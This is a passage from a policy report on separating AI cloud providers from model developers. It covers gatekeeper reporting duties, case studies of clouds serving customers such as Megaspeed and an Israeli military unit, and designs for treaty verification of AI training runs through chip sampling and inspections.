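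Random assignment is the main part of the Gujarat system that could not carry over. A regulator could not randomly assign Anthropic to a cloud, because developers design their software for particular chips and sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. The regulator could instead choose the auditor who checks a cloud's records and pay that auditor from a fee on all clouds. This would work for an integrated firm as well as a neutral cloud, although the auditor would need access to both the lab's records and the cloud's.

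### Making reports harder to avoid

If every cloud has to report the same facts, a developer gains little by switching. Requiring all clouds to report each customer's chip-hours would therefore make *π* much smaller, provided customers expected every cloud to obey. Asking clouds to report suspicious customers would reduce *π* less, because customers could still look for the cloud slowest to become suspicious.

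Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on money-laundering rules, to require lawyers, investment banks and accountants to report clients they suspect of wrongdoing. Because suspicion is a low standard, these gatekeepers would have to act early, before they became too attached to a valuable deal, and would find it harder to avoid responsibility by not looking for wrongdoing.

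It is hard to decide how much protection a gatekeeper should get in return for reporting. If a report protects it from all further liability, it has less reason to keep investigating, but if the protection is narrow, the report may increase its liability by proving that it knew something was wrong. A law for cloud providers would face the same choice. One solution would be to protect a provider from its customer's lawsuits but still require it to monitor the customer's use of chips.

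Tuch supports the proposal and would also encourage gatekeepers working on the same deal to share information, since each may know too little to be suspicious. Cloud providers could have the same problem when a developer splits its work among them. Developers would probably object less to this sharing if the providers were neutral, which would be an advantage of separation even if neutral providers were no stricter.

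### How researchers could test clouds

Researchers could adapt the shell-company experiment to AI clouds. They could pose as developers who want to rent several thousand chips, randomly vary the price they offer and the warning signs in their requests, and record which clouds ask for proof of identity. They could also repeat the test after a change in the law. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) combined the original shell-company experiment with a second round in 2020–2021, totaling more than 12,000 requests, and compared the results with changes in countries' rules.

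Such a test would work better for small clouds than for large ones. If 100 neoclouds were split into two equal groups and each received one request, a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups would barely be statistically significant. Only a handful of large clouds also develop frontier models, too few for a reliable statistical comparison with neutral ones. A cloud's response to a stranger's email would also be weak evidence of whether it would report an existing customer worth billions of dollars a year.

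## How clouds with and without a stake have behaved: the cases

The direct evidence about clouds comes from a few episodes in which a customer broke a rule, or appeared to, and the provider's response later became public. These episodes are hard to use for comparing neutral clouds with others, because almost every large provider now has a financial stake in an AI developer.

### Who holds shares in whom

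Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offer price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but under the current terms it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less.

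In November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed up to $10 billion, according to Thairath Online. Both also bought shares when Anthropic went public. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Nvidia's purchase at $10 billion, which would be just under 1% of the company. OpenAI, which has some of the same investors, announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion.

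| Shareholder | Company | Known holding or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, partly conditional |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Roughly 27% in March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion committed, plus shares bought at the public offering |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion committed; $10 billion of shares bought at the public offering |
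| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | An early stake, plus $2 billion invested in January 2026 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $350 million of shares, agreed in March 2025 |

Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares, and the company's seven co-founders keep control through a special class of stock. But if the shares fell 2% below the offer price, Amazon would lose about $3.2 billion and Google $2.9 billion.

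Non-voting shares could also be a problem for Ramzanali's sample bill. Amazon's stake would be below the bill's 25% test for control even if Amazon converted all its notes. The bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", meaning influence over strategic decisions or access to sensitive information. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, that selling its models through the clouds gives the cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". But this visibility comes from reselling, which the bill would also ban. Amazon could then argue that its shares gave it neither influence nor information, and try to keep them.

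### Clouds that depend on a few customers

CoreWeave disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. CoreWeave later signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta, so it probably relies less on Microsoft now. However, Microsoft and Nvidia, CoreWeave's main chip supplier, both hold stakes in OpenAI. If CoreWeave reported OpenAI to the authorities, it could anger Nvidia and two of its largest customers, OpenAI and Microsoft.

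CoreWeave may not meet the strict definition of a neutral cloud, since it launched a fund in September 2025 to invest in AI start-ups. But one of its contracts with Nvidia could make it more independent of its customers. That same month, Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave would therefore lose less by turning a customer away.

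Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is clearest in its future contracts. Oracle reported $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's contract was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. If both figures are right, OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's contracted revenue. Its payments would average about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue in the financial year that ended in May 2025. These figures are a year old, but they show that a ban on shareholdings would do little to make Oracle independent of its largest AI customer.

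Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and also sells it computing capacity. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. Assuming 30% of that is profit, a year's business would earn Amazon $3.3 billion, about as much as it would lose if Anthropic's share price fell 2%. By the reasoning in the previous section, selling the shares would remove about half of Amazon's financial reason to stay silent. The proportion could be higher, because Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if it stops using the capacity.

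Clouds also earn fees when they resell a developer's models. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces accounted for roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A cloud with these arrangements loses money if a developer has to withdraw a model, even if the cloud owns no shares in the developer.

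### What investors can learn from developers

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information. Its staff found that the cloud providers had received equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with varying rights to be consulted, exercise some control and require exclusivity.

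The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. Such an investment gives the cloud provider both shares in the developer and a large customer. If a separation law made the provider sell its shares, the developer would still be its customer.

The FTC's staff also warned that the partnerships could give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. A provider might know, for example, how well an unreleased model performed, which it could not learn from chip-hours or power use. A provider that sold its stake would have less reason to protect the developer, but if it also lost access to this information, it would have less to report. A regulator could still get the information by demanding it from the developer directly.

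The study concerned competition and did not cover whether the clouds would report a partner's violations. Lichtenberg recounts that Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic told investors that the conflicts were hard to anticipate or mitigate fully. Neither statement is evidence that a cloud has concealed anything.

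### Shenzhen University and Amazon

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules barred Nvidia from selling these chips to Chinese customers but did not generally bar cloud providers from renting them out. The university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary.

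The journalists found the purchase in public tender documents. They reviewed more than 50 and identified at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. One was Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that Alibaba co-founded. It told Reuters that it had not gone through with its planned purchase from Amazon. Amazon said that it complied with all applicable US laws.

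The law best explains Amazon's conduct. Amazon was an integrated firm with a stake in Anthropic, but it had no known interest in the university, and $28,000 was trivial revenue. A neutral cloud would have had no greater duty to refuse or report the customer. The intermediary may also have mattered, since a cloud that checks only its direct customers would have checked the reseller rather than the university.

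Rules designed to find large training runs would have missed this account too. At $3 per chip-hour, $28,000 would rent one H100 for just over a year. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that chip would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The account would also have been far below the limit in the November 2026 rule. The case is therefore useful evidence about identity checks and resellers, but much weaker evidence about whether Amazon would report a frontier developer.

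### Megaspeed and its largest customer

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia, mostly through subsidiaries. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The company is not known for developing models, so in that respect it looks like a neutral cloud.

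The New York Times reported, however, that Megaspeed's main customer and backer was Alibaba, which develops models and runs its own cloud. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that Alibaba committed to becoming a customer, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money and buy chips. Megaspeed then placed the chips in other companies' data centers, where Alibaba and its customers could use them remotely.

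Corporate records support part of this account. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix did not meet certain obligations, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

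Reuters later reviewed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne published the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The records include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The capacity agreements ran through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

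Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks of 72 chips rather than single servers. If so, the 440 systems would contain about 31,700 chips, nearly a hundred times as many as an overseas data center can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

#### The allegations and the official findings

The allegations concern both remote rental and smuggling. Renting Chinese companies remote access to chips overseas was largely outside US export controls until November 2026, although rules from 2023 restricted some shipments of chips bought on their behalf. Smuggling the chips into China was illegal. Five people told The New York Times that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Two of them said chips meant for such data centers were sometimes smuggled into China. The contract records Reuters reviewed do not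 identify the final users and contain no evidence of hardware reaching China.

US officials began investigating before the story became public. According to a joint statement released by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

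The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed and notes that the department did not say a diversion had occurred. Singapore is also investigating. Its prime minister said the authorities had released Huang because they had no basis for prosecuting her, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

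Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It also says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

#### What best explains Megaspeed's conduct

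Revenue and financing explain Megaspeed's willingness to serve Alibaba better than ownership does. Megaspeed had no known stake in a developer, but it appears to have built much of its business on one developer's commitments. A rule against clouds owning developers would not, by itself, have changed this relationship. Ramzanali's bill could have applied if Alibaba had been able to direct Megaspeed's important decisions, but a customer's deposits and a pledge of assets would not prove that it had such control. The law also matters, because much of the reported rental business may have been legal.

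Nvidia gave up a customer worth billions of dollars within about a month of the Commerce Department's request for records. The joint statement does not include Nvidia's reasons, but the timing suggests that the risk of enforcement mattered more to the company than the revenue. This fits the argument that better detection can change a gatekeeper's behaviour even if its commercial interests stay the same.

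Publicity probably affected the timing of the official response. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes growing pressure from Congress, including a proposal by Senator Ricketts to force a decision within 30 days. But publicity does not explain how the investigation began, since the department had been looking into the company for about two years.

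The case also shows how hard it can be to keep track of compute holders. Liang reports that Megaspeed's parent company is called Swiftdata, and that journalists who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm there. Bloomberg had described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed placed its chips in data centers that other companies ran, so a list giving only holders' registered addresses would not show an inspector where the chips were.

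### Microsoft and suspected copying of OpenAI's models

In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies investigated whether the group had broken OpenAI's terms. The Financial Times reported that they had also blocked accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's.

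In this case Microsoft, a company with a stake, detected a possible violation before journalists did. Its stake is a good explanation. Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, the suspected victim, and copying could reduce the value of that investment, so Microsoft had a reason to watch for it. If OpenAI were the suspect, the same stake would give Microsoft a reason to stay silent.

Microsoft also had other reasons to act, since it sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and had a commercial relationship to protect. A neutral cloud that hosted OpenAI might therefore have raised the same alarm. Microsoft reported to a business partner, and it is unclear from press accounts whether it told the authorities, so the case provides little evidence of how it would treat a duty to report customers to a regulator.

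The day after Bloomberg's report, Microsoft nevertheless added DeepSeek's R1 model to its catalogue for cloud customers. An integrated firm can thus protect its investment from a rival and still profit from that rival's model. SpaceX's rental of chips to Anthropic also suggests that revenue can matter more than rivalry.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, and that Microsoft did not provide technology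 for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft reached this conclusion without reading the customer's files. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends relying on similar records. Microsoft's records were enough to support a decision once somebody knew what to look for, but the company had not acted on them before then.

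Publicity explains this case best. Microsoft had no known stake in the customer, and its terms of service already prohibited the conduct. Yet in May 2025, after earlier press reports and employee protests, it announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. It added that it had limited visibility into how customers used software on their own machines. More specific reporting in August led to a different result within about seven weeks.

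Microsoft disabled particular services but kept other business with the Israeli military, so revenue may have limited its response. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data center soon after the story appeared and, according to sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If the transfer happened, Microsoft's refusal would have made the conduct less convenient without stopping it.

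Microsoft itself detected the extraction of OpenAI's data, but it acted on the Israeli unit's violations only after press reports. Its investment in OpenAI could explain the difference, but better visibility could explain it equally well. Microsoft helped run the service from which someone was extracting the data, and it could see unusual traffic there. It could not see inside the Israeli unit's files in the same way.

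### The cases that stay private

These four cases cannot show whether neutral clouds are stricter. Only Megaspeed resembles a neutral cloud, and the allegations against it remain unproven. None involves a cloud deciding whether to report its own lab or a frontier developer it partly owned. The customers also range in size from a university with a $28,000 account to one of the largest technology companies in China.

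Most of the cases are known because they became scandals. When a cloud refuses a suspicious customer, neither side has much reason to announce it, and a successful cover-up leaves no public record either. Journalists also probably watch large American companies more closely than small neoclouds. Suppose neutral clouds wrongly served 50 customers and journalists discovered one of them, while integrated firms wrongly served 10 and journalists discovered two. The neutral clouds would look better even though they had wrongly served five times as many customers.

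Regulators could get better evidence by requiring every cloud to report how many large customers it had checked, questioned and refused. They would also need to audit a random sample of the customers each cloud accepted, because a low number of refusals could mean either lax checks or honest customers. If they broke down the results by the cloud's stake in each customer and by each customer's share of the cloud's revenue, they could begin to separate the effect of owning a developer from the effect of depending on one for revenue.

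## Counting firms, sites and chips in treaty verification

A domestic regulator can supervise AI mainly through companies, because it can fine them and demand their records. Under a treaty, one state would have to check what happens inside another, where it has no such powers and may not trust the local regulator. Researchers have therefore designed verification around things inspectors can visit and count. In most designs, the number of companies matters much less than the number of data centers and chips.

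### What an inspector would check

A state would first declare its large data centers and provide an inventory of its chips. An inspector could visit some of the data centers, while satellite images, electricity data and intelligence would help find any the state had left out. The inspector could also pick serial numbers from the inventory and ask to see those chips. The hardest task would be finding out what the chips had done. For that, the inspector would compare records from the machines with the developer's account of the models it had trained.

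*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early detailed way to verify rules on AI training, and later designs borrow from it. At random moments, software built into each chip would store a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code that in practice only that data could produce. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would test whether the training described in the transcript could have produced the stored hashes, using methods meant to keep the data secret. Governments would also track chip sales so that inspectors knew who owned every chip.

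Inspectors would not need to examine every chip, because they could detect a whole training run from a single one. They could visit the data center, or the owner could send the selected servers to a neutral inspection site. Shavit acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

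### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a randomly chosen chip has a probability *q* of holding evidence of a prohibited run. If inspectors examine *s* chips, their chance of finding at least one with evidence is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one chip that holds evidence of a prohibited run, inspectors have to examine about 2.3/*q* chips, where *q* is the share of all chips that hold such evidence. Shavit gives an example with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A prohibited run of about 10^25 operations lasting 30 days would need at least 1,270 of them. If each chip stores a code every ten days on average, about 95% of those 1,270 chips would hold evidence after 30 days. This makes *q* about 0.00012, so inspectors would have to examine roughly 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year.

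Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 232 inspectors would be needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch because they use more chips, so about 23 inspectors would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

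The formula includes the number of chips but not the number of companies, so if inspectors sample the same share of every company's chips, they have the same chance of catching a training run whether five companies own the chips or fifty. Shavit recommends treating all the world's chips as a single pool, partly because several companies could contribute to one run.

The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so doubling the stock of chips would double the inspections even if no company split. Shavit's example implies a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million, for which the formula gives about 155,000 inspections a year.

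### Three later designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the first task, inspectors would confirm that developers had produced their models and outputs as they claimed, and that the declared models, data and code had the properties the rules require. For the second, inspectors would check that the declared jobs account for all the computing in known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered stock of chips.

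Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of computing, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. States could start using the last three with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers still need substantial research before states can rely on them.

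In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Governments might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips within several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

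The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. The EU imposes its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but does not ban them.

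The draft would also require states to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The limit in the November 2026 US export rule is about 47 times as high.

States would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections, but would not have to include the owner's name. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored building and use them remotely. The treaty could therefore reduce the number of sites even if the number of owners grew.

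| Design | What inspectors mainly count | Scale it covers | Estimate of staff or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Individual chips | Adjustable; the example uses 10^25 operations | About 232 inspectors |
| Baker and colleagues | Computing done by declared and undeclared chips | Thousands of chips for several months | Staff-based layers soonest; technical layers need more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Data centers and groups of chips inside them | Small data centers as well as large ones | A few years of serious effort |
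| Scher and colleagues | Clusters of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days for the register, but up to two years to find the smallest clusters |

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect finding clusters of 16 to 100 to take two years, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for these. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could have filled at most 2,000 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the real number of clusters must be much lower because the largest campuses hold hundreds of thousands each.

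The number of sites matters more if inspectors have to stay at each one. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the two resident inspectors that US regulators place at every commercial nuclear plant. If the United States and China each kept one inspector at every one of 500 data centers, they would need 1,000 people on duty, more than three times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. Harack and colleagues hope automated checks could do most of this work.

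### Sampling sites after a split

Suppose a state has declared *N* data centers and one of them is breaking the rules. If inspectors visit *n* of them, chosen at random, and a visit always reveals a breach, their chance of finding it is *n*/*N*. Ten visits give a 25% chance if there are 40 sites and 12.5% if there are 80. Splitting the companies that own the 40 sites leaves the chance at 25%.

Inspectors are less likely to find a breach if the split leads companies to build more sites. The table includes a case in which four labs leave their parent companies and each builds one data center. The last column assumes that the breach continues and that inspectors choose sites at random again in each round.

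| After the split | Sites | Chance in one round of 10 visits | Visits needed for 25% | Chance over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ownership changes | 40 | 25% | 10 | 58% |
| Four labs each build a site | 44 | 23% | 11 | 54% |
| The number of sites doubles | 80 | 12.5% | 20 | 33% |

Even the last row may exaggerate the problem. If the number of sites doubled because owners replaced each one with two half as large, a run that had filled one old site would now occupy two of the 80. Ten visits would then have a 23.6% chance of finding at least one of them, almost the same as before. The lower figure in that row applies when the prohibited work still fits into a single site.

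The result also depends on how the treaty sets the number of visits. If ten companies had four sites each and the treaty allowed one visit per company, inspectors would have a 25% chance of choosing the right site. If every company then divided its sites equally between two successors, the same rule would allow 20 visits and raise the chance to 50%, but the inspectors would have to double their budget.

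### What inspectors would notice after a split

Separating cloud computing from AI development would lead more companies to claim confidentiality. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to report all the code and data for any run above 10^22 operations before the run began. An integrated firm would decide internally how to provide them. After a split, the lab would want to protect its code and data, while the cloud provider would want to protect its network and its other customers. Their contract might forbid the provider to show inspectors anything about the lab's work. Governments would need domestic laws that override such contracts, as the United States needed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the chemical weapons treaty.

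A split would also divide the records between two companies. In Shavit's design, one party owns the chips, trains the model and provides both the chip logs and the transcript. If the cloud company held the logs and the lab held the transcript, inspectors could check one company's evidence against the other's, as a domestic regulator could with bills and compute estimates. A false account would then require help from people at both companies. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

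Separate records would help much more against a dishonest company than against a dishonest government. A government that secretly wanted a prohibited model could order both companies to cooperate, and Shavit considers the possibility of a state forcing several firms to take part. A treaty between rivals mainly concerns the state's own conduct, so separate records would help less here than in domestic regulation.

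Splits could also create more sites whose owner, operator and user are in different countries. In a similar arrangement, Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly placed chips in Malaysian data centers for a Chinese developer. Under the MIRI draft, Malaysia would have to register the chips because they are on its territory. Each state would also have to report large training runs by any entity in its jurisdiction, so China might have to report a large run on those chips. Singapore might have nothing to register, although its courts could most easily make Megaspeed disclose its records. A register that listed each site's owner, operator and user would help inspectors work out which government to ask.

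The number of companies would matter more for treaties that rely on domestic regulators. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and compare it with civil aviation, where an international body checks whether states have put common standards into their own laws. The international body would deal with one regulator per state, and each regulator would have more firms to supervise. States would get less reliable information, but they could protect their secrets better.

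### Could a neutral operator host verification?

Separating cloud computing from AI development makes a cloud operator neutral between AI developers, but rival states need one that is neutral between governments, which is much harder to find. An American cloud company that develops no models still has to obey American courts and export rules, and a Chinese one has to assist China's police and state security agencies. Neither government would be likely to let a company from the other country examine its most valuable models, even if that company were fully independent of AI developers.

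Harack and colleagues suggest a data center that does not depend on trust in its operator. A developer would train its model at its own site, where monitoring hardware would produce codes tied to the data and software used. The developer would later send the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data center. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test whether the run had followed the rules, release only the results and delete the data. If automated tests could not settle a question, human assessors inside the building could examine the evidence and send out a yes-or-no answer.

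Both sides would inspect the neutral center's hardware, and nothing would enter or leave without their agreement. Each might also keep the right to wipe its computers if the other tried to seize them. The building could belong to an international institution or stand in a third country not closely aligned with either side.

The host government could still take the building by force, as Harack and colleagues accept. It could also control which people and equipment reached the site. Having several centers in different countries would make it harder for any one host to demand concessions by threatening a shutdown. Export controls are another source of pressure. A center in Singapore would probably need American chips, and under the November 2026 rule it could need a US licence if it supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. A treaty would therefore have to exempt verification centers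 from these controls or guarantee their chip supply.

A neutral cloud could plausibly provide the building, power and maintenance under this arrangement. States would rely on their own inspections, so the operator's nationality would matter less than it does for an ordinary cloud, but China would probably still not accept an American contractor. The operator's lack of a stake in AI development would mainly reassure developers, which might otherwise worry about sending their models to a competitor.

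Such a center is not yet proven. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They also raise the more ambitious possibility that states could gradually move ordinary AI development into large neutral centers. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, and a state that abandoned the treaty would risk losing the compute it had placed abroad. This would change the number of sites far more than dividing Google or Amazon would.

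### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections show that an international body can check many sites. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, under agreements with 190 states. In 2023, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, Nuclear Engineering International reported. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency also relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, which reveal tampering between visits.

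This costs little compared with the AI industry's spending. An EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts reported that states still owed it €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's regular budget. The full regular budget, which also covers programmes other than nuclear verification, was therefore somewhat more than €370 million. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX roughly that much every two weeks. The EU warned that the unpaid contributions could leave the agency short of cash. MIRI's proposed treaty body might be more vulnerable to missed payments, since its regular budget would come from the members of its executive council, initially only the United States and China.

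The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest on what inspectors can measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. AI inspectors would therefore have to find a prohibited training run before it finished or soon after. They also could not tell a harmful run from a harmless one by looking at the machines, because both can use the same chips.

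The amount of compute that inspectors need to watch also changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the smallest dangerous cluster today had 10,000 H100s, the smallest in three years would have about 370. The number of sites under inspection would grow quickly. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. Because the compute needed keeps falling, the MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient training as well as large training runs, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

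The IAEA's main task is inspecting states without nuclear weapons, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires, while an AI treaty would have to begin with the two leading AI powers. The US–Soviet arms control treaties are a closer precedent in that respect. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's weapons sites in the first few years. But those were military sites that governments controlled directly, whereas most large AI data centers belong to companies, which can sell chips or rent them to a new developer within weeks.

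### International talks in late 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating inspections of this kind. In September 2026, Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, presidents Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington. Wu reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

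In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump had ordered a dialogue on superintelligence and that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

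The United Nations has also taken up verification, though only as a subject of study. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on how outsiders could confirm claims about a model's training, abilities and safety tests.

An incident channel depends on each government to report its own problems, so it doesn't require counting firms, sites or chips. Scher and colleagues include secure communication channels in the second of six stages towards their treaty. In the same stage, the two governments confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers each year. This exchange would give inspectors their first list of sites, but neither government appears to have publicly agreed to it.
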